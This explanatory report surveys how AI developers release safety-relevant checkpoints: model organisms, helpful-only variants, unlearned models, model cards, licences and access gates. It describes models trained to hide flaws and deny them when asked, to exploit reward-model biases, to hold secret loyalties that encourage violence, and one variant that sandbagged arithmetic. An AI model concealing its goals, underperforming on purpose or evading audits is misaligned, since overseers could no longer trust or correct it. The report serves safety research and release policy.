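# Release norms for safety-relevant model checkpoints: research-use agreements, model cards and not-for-deployment labels

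## The kinds of checkpoint and the terms used to release them

Release norms for safety-relevant checkpoints are the agreements, labels and documents that AI developers and safety researchers attach to model weights they publish for study, not for public use. The checkpoints include models with deliberately planted flaws, models with altered refusal behavior, and small models that only screen the text going into and out of a larger one. Most of the paperwork comes from ordinary model releases, where the publisher hopes people will use the model, so it fits awkwardly when a model is meant only for study.

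### Weights, checkpoints and refusals

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into output text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using example text, and they largely determine how the model behaves. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. One model can have many checkpoints, because developers save copies during training and anyone who trains the model further produces a new one. A checkpoint consists of one or more files, which can be copied like any others.

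The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by researchers from many countries, divides the making of a general-purpose model into two main stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of data. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well answer a question about making a weapon. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of data, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. Part of this work is safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse some requests. A developer might, for instance, train it on conversations in which the assistant declines to help make a weapon.

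Those refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who has the weights can change the refusals with further training. Companies that run chatbots usually add filters outside the model that block harmful prompts and replies. These filters offer little protection once the model is on someone else's machine. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) note that it is useful for developers to release filters with the weights, but that anyone running the model can easily turn them off.

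### Why nobody can take published weights back

Open weights are weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whatever the licence says. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, because most developers withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report* sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to releases of weights, data and code with no restriction on use. The most important step for this report is in the middle of that scale, where weights become public, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary there.

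A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or another company controls. Users send it text through a website or an API, which lets other people's software connect to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor usage, limit how fast users send requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards, and withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded.

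Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which means it can never withdraw that model in the same way.

A website that hosts the files can still delete them. The best-known host is Hugging Face's Hub, which had over 2 million models in July 2026, according to its *Hub documentation*. The *International AI Safety Report* counts deletion as a significant barrier for casual users, but existing copies remain, and a determined person needs only one. Deletion is presumably more effective early, when only a dozen people have downloaded a research checkpoint, than after a popular one has been copied across the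 web.

Monitoring fails because a model can run on a private computer without contacting anyone. Only the largest models are expensive enough to deter private use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally would take at least eight high-end processors, costing about $200,000 excluding servers, while small models built from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

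A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but can only encourage users to adopt it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. On the Hub, an author can fill in a field that puts a link to the newer version on the old model's page, but only people who return to that page will see it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never withdraw them once they are open.

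### Four kinds of checkpoint

A diagnostic checkpoint is published so that others can study a behaviour or test a method. The clearest example is the model organism, a checkpoint that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The term comes from biology, and in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, compares the work to giving mice a disease in order to understand it. When a detection method finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. *Model organisms of misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from a team at Anthropic, therefore recommends planting a flaw first and then seeing which methods catch it. It also acknowledges that the least realistic of these models show only that a behaviour is possible, and give little idea of how likely it is to arise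 by itself.

In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained and released 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight chat model, and trained it to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. Further training discouraged the model from admitting to the behaviour when asked. This second step is good experimental design, but it complicates release because someone who finds a model without its documentation cannot rely on asking the model what it is.

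An edited checkpoint is a released model whose weights someone has altered afterwards to add, weaken or remove a behaviour or some knowledge. A researcher might train an open-weight model to forget hazardous facts about viruses, which is usually called "unlearning", and publish the result as a safer version. Someone else might weaken the same model's refusals. A removal tool is software designed to strip a model of its trained refusals. Filtering hazardous text out of the data before pre-training clearly does not count as an edit, because the model never learned the material from that text.

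Helpful-only variants are versions of a model that a developer trains to comply with requests the normal version refuses. Developers usually make them for testing, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge from its refusals. Helpful-only variants can also generate training data. Sheshadri and colleagues produced some of the training conversations for AuditBench by having a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet play the flawed assistant, which the normal version would presumably have sometimes refused to do. They released the 56 models and the training data, but not the Claude variant.

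Unlike the other kinds of checkpoint, safety classifiers are deployed, though users don't see them. A classifier reads a piece of text and returns a label or a score. An early model of a similar kind is TOXICITY, which Jigsaw developed in 2017 to estimate how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. A chatbot's safety classifier assesses the user's prompt or the chatbot's reply in a similar way. Publishing a classifier lets outsiders measure its mistakes, but it probably also lets attackers test attacks on it in private. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a similar risk, that open models can help people find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

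The categories overlap in how the checkpoints are made. A model organism and a model with weakened refusals may both start from the same public chat model and go through similar further training. They differ in purpose, which isn't recorded in the weights, so it has to be stated in an accompanying document.

### Model cards, licences and gates

That document is normally the model card, which states a model's origin, intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly Google researchers, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They objected that companies were using trained models in policing, hiring and medicine with no standard account of how well the models worked or for whom. Errors came to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. Joy Buolamwini, for example, was a graduate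 student when she reported that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The proposed card was one or two pages long and similar to the datasheets that makers of electronic components had long supplied.

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections. The first three are model details (who made the model, when, its version and its licence), intended use, and factors (the groups of people and the conditions across which performance might vary). The other six are metrics (with a prompt to state any decision threshold), evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. For diagnostic checkpoints, the most important item is a small one under intended use, the list of out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled this list on the warning labels on food and toys. A not-for-deployment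 label, a statement that nobody should serve the checkpoint to users, is a similar warning. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on its writer's honesty.

A model card is a plain text file. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the Hub's guide as it stood in June 2026, describes two parts, prose for people to read and a block of metadata that the website uses to sort and filter models. The metadata can name the licence and the base model, meaning the model the new one started from. The model's page then shows whether the new model is a fine-tune of the base model, a compressed copy, a blend of several models, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. Software can therefore identify which model an edited checkpoint came from, provided that the checkpoint's author filled in the field. Hugging Face's *Building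 a model card*, a lesson in the company's online course, strongly recommended cards in August 2026 but noted that publishing a model did not require one.

A licence is the legal text that sets what a recipient may do with the files. It may allow almost anything, or forbid commercial use or listed harmful uses. Terms that restrict weights to research form a research-use agreement. The recipient may accept it through the licence itself, by clicking a box or by signing a contract, but none of these methods physically prevents prohibited uses.

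Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of Hugging Face models for Dell's customers, defines a gated model as one whose author has enabled access requests, so users must log in and request access before downloading it. How restrictive this is depends on whether approval is automatic or manual. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, which described the same mechanism for data in November 2024, gave automatic approval as the default, so anyone who agreed to share a username and email address got access immediately. Authors could instead choose to approve each person manually. They could also block someone later, but this would not remove files that person had already downloaded.

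### Operating points, over-refusal and risk

Four more terms concern how well safeguards work and how much harm a release does.

An operating point is the threshold or setting at which someone runs a system, and it sets the balance between missed harms and false alarms. If a classifier scores prompts from 0 to 1, blocking everything above 0.3 will catch more harmful prompts than blocking everything above 0.9, but will also block more harmless ones.

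Over-refusal means refusing or blocking an acceptable request, as when a chatbot will not explain how to kill a process on a computer.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds, given what people can already do with existing models and other means. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

### What the norms have to settle

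Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work inside needs direct access to the weights, which an API does not give, and that publishing the weights lets other people check a developer's claims about a model's abilities and safety. Several of the auditing tools that AuditBench compares, for example, read or alter the model's internal activity as it processes text, which can't be done through a chat window. A claim that a method detects hidden loyalties is hard to trust if only the team that planted the loyalties can run the test.

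The same download works equally well for other purposes. Tse and colleagues stress that even unskilled users can misuse a model, since one capable group can strip its safeguards and repost it for everyone else. Someone could also deploy a diagnostic checkpoint by mistake. The Hub lets visitors list all the models derived from a given base model. A developer looking for a version of a popular chat model could pick a model organism from that list, see that it answers normally in a quick trial, and build a product on it.

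A developer can restrict access to a model without withholding it entirely, by releasing it in stages to widening groups, giving vetted researchers access in a controlled setting, or approving each download. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The model comes from Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

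Their framework deals with models near the limit of current capability, and a company with such a model can afford to vet people. Academic groups and small teams also make diagnostic checkpoints, but they often cannot afford vetting. Checkpoints also differ in how much care they need. AuditBench includes versions built on a 14-billion-parameter model, and screening everyone who wants a small model that flatters its users would probably cost more than the danger justifies. A helpful-only version of a leading model needs more care, because the refusals it lacks may have been the main safeguard against dangerous answers.

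## Which diagnostic and edited weights are published and which are kept back

Researchers rarely publish every part of a safety experiment. They may publish the altered weights, an adapter for a public model, the training data, or the code that generated the data. Anyone with enough computing power can remake the model from the training data and code, so withholding the weights achieves little once the data is public.

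### The auditing game and its public replica

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams of people to identify the objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the teams succeeded, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount in the AuditBench paper.

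Anthropic kept the original auditing game model internal, most likely because it was built on one of the company's closed models. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a replica based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, along with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They wrote that Anthropic's audits of production models had drawn on methods from the game, and that more public model organisms would help auditing research.

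Sheshadri and colleagues made the replica in three stages. First they trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. Then they showed it pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the one that exploited more of the biases. They chose this method because it is simpler than the reinforcement learning Anthropic had used, which needs complex infrastructure with little open-source support. Finally they used Claude to question the model, and used the resulting confessions to train it to stop confessing. They left five biases out of the second stage as a test. The finished model exploited those as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim beyond the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

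The public replica's biases were harder to elicit than those of Anthropic's internal model. Having the internal model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal may not apply, revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Asking it to complete a third-person text about an assistant did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero for the replica. A method's score on the replica is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the internal model.

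Using a public base model let Sheshadri and colleagues study the replica with existing tools. The company Goodfire had already released sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B. These break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The researchers applied one to the replica and found a feature that was active where the model exploited a bias. They ran no new game with human teams, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

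### AuditBench

Testing an auditing method on one flawed model can't establish whether it works in general, because the method may depend on how that model acquired its flaw. AuditBench therefore varies the training. For each of the 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained one version on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 documents about fictitious tests in which an assistant had shown it. They then trained each version not to confess, using two methods separately, which gives four models per behaviour.

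The second round of training was necessary because the models sometimes confessed after the first. According to the March 2026 post by Sheshadri and colleagues announcing the benchmark, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger of the two methods reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The release included the models, their training data, the code that generated the data, an automated investigator and the evaluation framework. The investigator is an AI agent that questions a model, with or without extra tools, and then offers up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Several tools that helped with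 the easy models were useless or harmful on the hard ones, so publishing only the easy type would have given other researchers a misleading test.

Most of the behaviours are as mild as flattery. One model grows more and more cheerful, and another defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Others would matter in a real product, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, invented citations about AI safety, or a habit of steering users towards emotional attachment. None of the behaviours gives a user a dangerous ability that the ordinary Llama model lacks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it was the fictitious assistant. Someone who loads the weights without that prompt may see less of the flaw.

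It is hard for outsiders to tell exactly what has been released. The paper describes a second set of models built on Qwen 3 14B, but the announcement gives the base as Qwen3-32B. On 22 June 2026, the Hub account that holds the weights, auditing-agents, listed 154 models and 53 datasets, and the Qwen models among its recent entries had "32b" in their names. Some were named after "research sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), which isn't one of the paper's 14 behaviours. The names do state the flaw, which helps anyone who finds one of these models without having read the paper.

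### Models that generalise from bad examples

In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that some of them then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. This surprising result is called emergent misalignment. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o, but only OpenAI holds that model's weights, so the researchers could not publish their altered version. They did publish a fine-tuned Qwen-Coder-32B, in which the effect was weaker. This model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time, which made it awkward to study.

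Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) published all the code, data and fine-tuned models from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which aimed to produce better examples of emergently misaligned models. They used GPT-4o to write three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance, and used these to fine-tune nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights each. The best of these models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time.

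Readers of Turner and colleagues' announcement objected to the release of the training data as plain text, but not to the release of the weights. One commenter worried that web scrapers would collect the data and feed it into some future model's training. Turner and colleagues agreed that harm was unlikely but easy to guard against, so they compressed the files. Another reader suggested adding a password and printing it in the instructions, since a scraper might well unpack an ordinary archive. They seem to have done so, because a later reader asked where the password was. The password protects only against accidental collection, since anyone who wants the data can read the instructions.

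Another commenter doubted that the new models showed the original effect at all, arguing that bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is to either. Turner and colleagues replied that a model has generalised a long way if it was trained to recommend the wrong vitamin and then advises a user to murder her husband. The dispute is partly about what "broad" misalignment means, but the sceptic can test the claim because the models are public.

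Anthropic reported that models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks, but it used its own production training environments, so outsiders can't examine the experiment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to reproduce the result with public programming problems and two open-weight model families, Olmo-3 and gpt-oss. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom published their code with some of the checkpoints and sample outputs, which lets outsiders examine their work in some detail.

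A severe flaw can make the decision to release a model harder. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. On ordinary prompts the models were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and auditors who did not know the politician's identity never exposed the loyalty by questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger refer to the politician only as "A", and their abstract does not announce a release of weights, whereas the AuditBench abstract does. This is weak evidence that they kept the models back, but doing so would have been reasonable.

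### Checkpoints meant to be safer

For several years, researchers who edited models to make them less dangerous usually relied on unlearning, with disappointing results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, conclude from earlier studies that at most a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo such safeguards. The edits had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it from the weights. Unlearned checkpoints are now more useful for testing than for use as safer models.

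O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried removing the material before the model could learn it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods, and flagged any document that contained at least two. A small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

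The tests used questions about biology that relates to weapons but is not itself dangerous. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. In a format that hides the alternative answers, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2%. The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than models that had undergone unlearning, though they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

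O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models:

- one trained on unfiltered data;
- five trained with different filters;
- four snapshots taken before the final training phase, one of them unfiltered;
- six with circuit breaking, an edit that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, two of them built on the unfiltered model;
- two trained on deliberately false biology, which had failed to improve on filtering alone.

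The other models in the safety release are much less useful without the unfiltered one. On its own, a filtered model's score of 35.4% might mean that the filter worked or that the model is bad at everything. The unfiltered model has the same design and was trained on the same amount of text, so a difference between the two is good evidence about the filter. Researchers can also compare the two models' internals to see how a model that never learned something differs from one that learned it and then had it suppressed. The equivalent control for AuditBench is ordinary Llama, which anyone can download. A pre-training experiment has no control until someone pays to train one, and few academic groups could afford a second run.

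The same reasoning applies to the two failed models, because a negative result is easier to trust and build on when other people can run the model that produced it.

O'Brien and colleagues justified the release by arguing that their models were weaker than available open-weight models of similar size. They had stopped training once the models reached 50% on the standard biology test. They kept back one item, the documents that the filter had removed, citing caution. This precaution is sensible but probably has a modest effect. The filtering code and the web corpus used for the main training phase are public, so a determined person could recover many of the documents by running the filter again.

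### Helpful-only variants stay inside

Developers have been much less willing to share helpful-only variants. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers report making a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe prompts, to test what the model might do if misused. OpenAI published gpt-oss with its refusals intact. Thinking Machines, an AI company, did much the same in 2026 with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests and testing them on weapons and hacking, but mentions no release of those versions. Anthropic has helpful-only versions of several Claude models, but outsiders mostly see only their outputs, such as the AuditBench training conversations.

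None of these developers appears to have published its helpful-only variants. Outsiders have published helpful-only models made from open weights, but nobody can use those to judge how good a developer's own test version was.

A faulty helpful-only variant can make a model look safer than it is. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from two research training programmes, one of them Anthropic's, examined the company's variants of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 variant still often refused harmful prompts. When a good score would have interfered with a goal it had been given, the Opus 4.5 variant deliberately did badly at simple arithmetic more often than the normal model. A test for dangerous capabilities that relied on either variant could underestimate what the model can do. The researchers could not work out why they differed, because the details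 of the variants' training aren't public.

Thinking Machines found that its helpful-only variants gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models offered, and used this finding to justify releasing the ordinary weights. The finding would seem to justify releasing the variants too, though the company doesn't discuss this. There are plausible reasons to hold them back. A ready-made variant saves a misuser some work even if it adds no new ability, and it would carry the company's name. For safety research, Thinking Machines favours giving vetted researchers direct access to weights before full release, which could in principle extend to the helpful-only variants.

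### A proposal to require small public models

Outsiders who want to study how a leading company trains its models usually have to rely on a replica built on a different base. In *Position*, a paper from the company Martian, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a law to change this. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability) would also have to publish a small "analog" of it. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, a closely matching design and the same training data and objectives. It would be trained partly by distillation, which means learning to imitate the large model's outputs.

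The laboratory would have one to three months after the large model's release to publish the weights, a model card, a general description of the training data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. It would first have to check that the analog did not help people misuse the larger model. The licence would be permissive but could include limited bans on uses such as surveillance. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and compulsory from the second, and regulators could fine laboratories that did not comply.

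Upadhyay and colleagues put the direct cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the analog | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the large model | $12,290 |
| Safety training | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | $1,813 |

Doubling the total to allow for staff would still leave it at about 0.2%.

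The training figure looks much too low. It assumes 5,700 processor-hours at an hourly price that matches Nvidia's H100 chip. At full speed, an H100 could perform roughly 2 × 10²² operations in that time. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 3.1 × 10²² for a single run of their slightly smaller model, on 550 billion tokens. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, and the analog is supposed to use the same data. The table also omits the cost of the security check that the proposal requires. The real cost might be millions of dollars. The largest companies could still afford that, but it weakens the "minimal cost" argument.

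The scientific case depends on whether findings from a small model apply to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found a way to suppress a planted backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. When they transferred the method to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, the rate at which the backdoor fired fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In a second experiment, researchers transferred similar interventions from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but the largest increase in size is eightfold, and an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its parent. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models, and regulators would presumably most like to study those behaviours. They also acknowledge that an analog could reveal trade secrets or take some customers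 from the main product, and they rely on the size cap and the delay to limit both risks.

An analog would complement a model organism by showing what a company's ordinary training produces, but it could not replace one because it would have no known flaw to test a detection method against.

### What the published checkpoints have in common

All the model organisms known to be public started from a model that anyone could already download. This removes the commercial obstacle, because nobody has to give away a closed model, and limits the added risk, because the release adds only the flaw. But a public base doesn't fully explain the decisions, since OpenAI and Thinking Machines published the ordinary versions of gpt-oss and Inkling but seem to have kept the helpful-only versions private.

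Mildness explains some of the difference, though it depends on what counts as mild. Turner and colleagues published all of the emergent-misalignment models, which sometimes recommend murder. Those models endanger a person who trusts their advice, but they give a criminal no new help. A helpful-only variant, by contrast, assists a person who already intends harm. The secret-loyalty models fall somewhere in between, because they could push a willing user towards violence without supplying any special knowledge.

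A model's small size seems to matter less than either. Most AuditBench models have 70 billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues released the full set. It is more relevant to compare a model with what people can already download, as O'Brien and colleagues and Thinking Machines both did when defending their releases.

There are few cases, and the properties tend to occur together, so it's hard to say which of them determines whether weights are published. Researchers also have little reason to announce a checkpoint they chose not to publish. O'Brien and colleagues are unusual in stating both what they withheld and why. They also want future researchers to build larger and more capable models for the same kind of study. Releasing those models would need a different defence, because the current one depends on the model being weaker than its public rivals.

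## Research-use agreements and gated downloads

A team that publishes a checkpoint can attach conditions to it. These range from a sentence in the licence to arrangements under which the user never receives the weights. The table lists the usual conditions from weakest to strongest.

| Condition | What the user must do | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Licence clause | Nothing before downloading | Nothing about the user |
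| Click-through gate | Log in, share contact details and accept the terms | Username, email address and time of the request |
| Manual approval | Apply and wait for a decision | The same, plus the answers on the form |
| Signed agreement | Persuade an institution to sign a contract | Which institution holds a copy, and usually why |
| Hosted access | Get approval, then send requests to the provider's computers | Potentially every request and reply |

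### Licence clauses

Anyone can download a model, ignore its licence and run it in private. The publisher can act only after hearing of a breach. It can then sue or ask a website to remove a copy, but a lawsuit requires a defendant within the court's jurisdiction.

Meta's licence terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, and Meta called the use unauthorised. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation as evidence that such terms are often hard to enforce, and concludes that policymakers should worry more about who can technically obtain the weights than about what the licence forbids. The case shows that a determined state can ignore a licence, but not how often licences work, because there is no record of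 the companies that read the terms and decided not to use the model.

In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory, introduced its ImpACT licences, which were meant to match the terms of use to the level of risk. They came in low-, medium- and high-risk versions, each of which could cover a dataset or a model. AI2 first published Dolma, a very large collection of training text, under the medium-risk licence. Users had to give their contact details and intended use, disclose anything they built from the data, pass on the same restrictions, and avoid listed uses such as military surveillance. In 2024 AI2 moved Dolma to an ordinary open-data licence.

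Tiers like these would suit diagnostic checkpoints, which range from harmless models that flatter users to models that never refuse requests. But the duty to disclose derivatives relies on users to report them, so the higher tiers are only as effective as the checks that accompany them.

### Click-through gates and manual approval

A click-through gate shows users the terms before the download starts. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, as of October 2026, access requests for both models and datasets are approved automatically by default. A model's author can add fields to the request form, such as the user's company, country and purpose, or a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use. Under automatic approval, nobody reads the answers before the user gets the files.

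The author can download a list of everyone who requested access, with names, email addresses and times. Scripts that fetch a gated model need a personal token, so each download is tied to an account. The account may reveal little about the person, since anyone can open one with a throwaway email address. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so a colleague who copies the files from a shared drive won't appear on the list.

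The author can reset a request instead of blocking the user outright. This withdraws access until the user accepts the terms again, which is useful when the terms have changed. Another setting blocks visitors from the European Union, for models whose licences forbid distribution there. It relies on the visitor's IP address, so a VPN would presumably get around it. Paying teams can also gate a whole collection of models and datasets together, so a group with dozens of model organisms would not have to handle each one separately.

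Manual approval is the first condition on the list that can keep someone out. Large publishers sometimes screen applicants outside Hugging Face. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, users applied on Meta's website. A script can then approve the accepted accounts through an interface that Hugging Face provides.

Screening takes staff time, and the reviewer sees little beyond what the applicant typed. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user was still waiting for access to several Llama models, and another user suggested finding an ungated copy. A user in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* had approval on Meta's site but not on the Hub. The reply was that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene, so the decision was Meta's.

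Refusals can be just as opaque. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider its rejection of a request to use an image model for academic robotics research. The applicant listed the Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation and asked whether Meta needed more information. The United States put that university on an export blacklist in 2020, which may explain the refusal. People who get access promptly have little reason to post about it, so these complaints don't show how often manual approval goes wrong.

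### The Secret Loyalties gate

In July 2026, Apart Research and Formation Research ran the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (Apart Research, 2026), a weekend event on models that secretly serve someone's interests. It invited participants to build such models, methods of detecting them and defences against them. In one track, participants received finished models and had to work out whether each had a secret loyalty and, if so, what triggered it.

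Alamerton published one of these models, *sl-organism-c-7b*, on the Hub. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The account presumably belongs to Lamerton, whose paper with Roger on secret loyalties also used Qwen 2.5 models, but Alamerton does not say whether the challenge models come from that paper. To download the files, a visitor must log in, agree to share contact information and accept the conditions. These limit access to "Secret Loyalties challenge participants and safety researchers" and include a warning that the model may contain a covert behaviour and an instruction not to deploy it. Alamerton's companion model, *sl-organism-a-7b*, has the same gate.

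It is unclear from the conditions whether a person checks each request. Automatic approval is the platform's default, and the circumstances also suggest it. The event lasted three days, which left participants little time to wait for a manual review. Hugging Face counted 1,562 downloads in the month before 31 July 2026, and reviewing that many requests by hand would be a lot of work, although one user can account for many downloads. The organisers could also have used a script to compare requests with the list of participants.

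If approval was automatic, the words "limited to" were only a request, since anyone could get access by clicking a button, whether or not they were a safety researcher. Manual approval would help less than one might expect, because there is no register of safety researchers and Alamerton does not define the term.

The gate is still useful. Finding the model's flaw was the task, so the flaw could not be in the model's name, as it is with the AuditBench models. The gate at least ensures that everyone who downloads the model from that page has had a chance to read the warning.

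2vane, one participant, was more careful with the method than Alamerton had been with the weights. In *LoyalLens*, 2vane published a detector that compares the internal activity of a suspect model with that of a matched control model. 2vane withheld the code that creates the loyal models, pending the organisers' review under the event's dual-use policy, but offered it on request. Publishing the detector while restricting the code is sensible, because anyone with the code and a public base model could make new loyal models that no gate covers. However, outsiders need 2vane's permission to repeat the whole experiment.

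### A permissive licence behind a gate

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 release of Apertus, a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The release includes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, but the download page has a gate that records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The gate also lets the team send updates to people who deploy the models, which could include warnings about serious faults.

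The Apache 2.0 licence lets a user repost the weights without a gate, and others can then lawfully obtain them without ever seeing the policy. It is also unclear how far the policy binds the first user, because the licence already gives that user very broad permission. Xu and colleagues state that they do not claim their practices are legally sufficient.

The same gate covers the checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which the team published so that researchers could trace how the models developed. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first fine-tuning stage contained refusals, and later stages added most of the safety behaviour. The earliest checkpoints therefore have weaker safeguards than the finished models, yet they are just as easy to get. That seems acceptable for Apertus, whose developers regard its limited capabilities as the main defence against malicious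 use, but it would be a poor precedent for a stronger model.

Xu and colleagues used at least three levels of access, with stricter limits on their riskiest material. They removed the refusals from a version of each release candidate and gave external evaluators access to it for testing. These versions are not on the list of released models. The team also kept its criteria for testing help with weapons and other serious crimes private, because criminals could use them, and offers its review of the models on request.

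### Signed agreements and two precedents

A signed agreement commits the researcher's institution, as well as the researcher, to the terms of use. The contract can name the people who may use the weights, require secure storage, forbid sharing and set a date for deletion. If the recipient breaks it, the provider has a known party to sue. But the provider can't see what happens on the recipient's computers without an audit, and both sides need lawyers, which a small research group may not have.

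OpenAI used research-use agreements for GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with four partner institutions, including Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin, so they could study misuse, bias and ways of detecting generated text.

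The delay gave researchers several months, but OpenAI could not control the timetable alone. In August two computer science graduates trained and published a similar model of the same size. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This could mean that the caution had worked or that the danger had been small, and there is no way to tell which from this episode.

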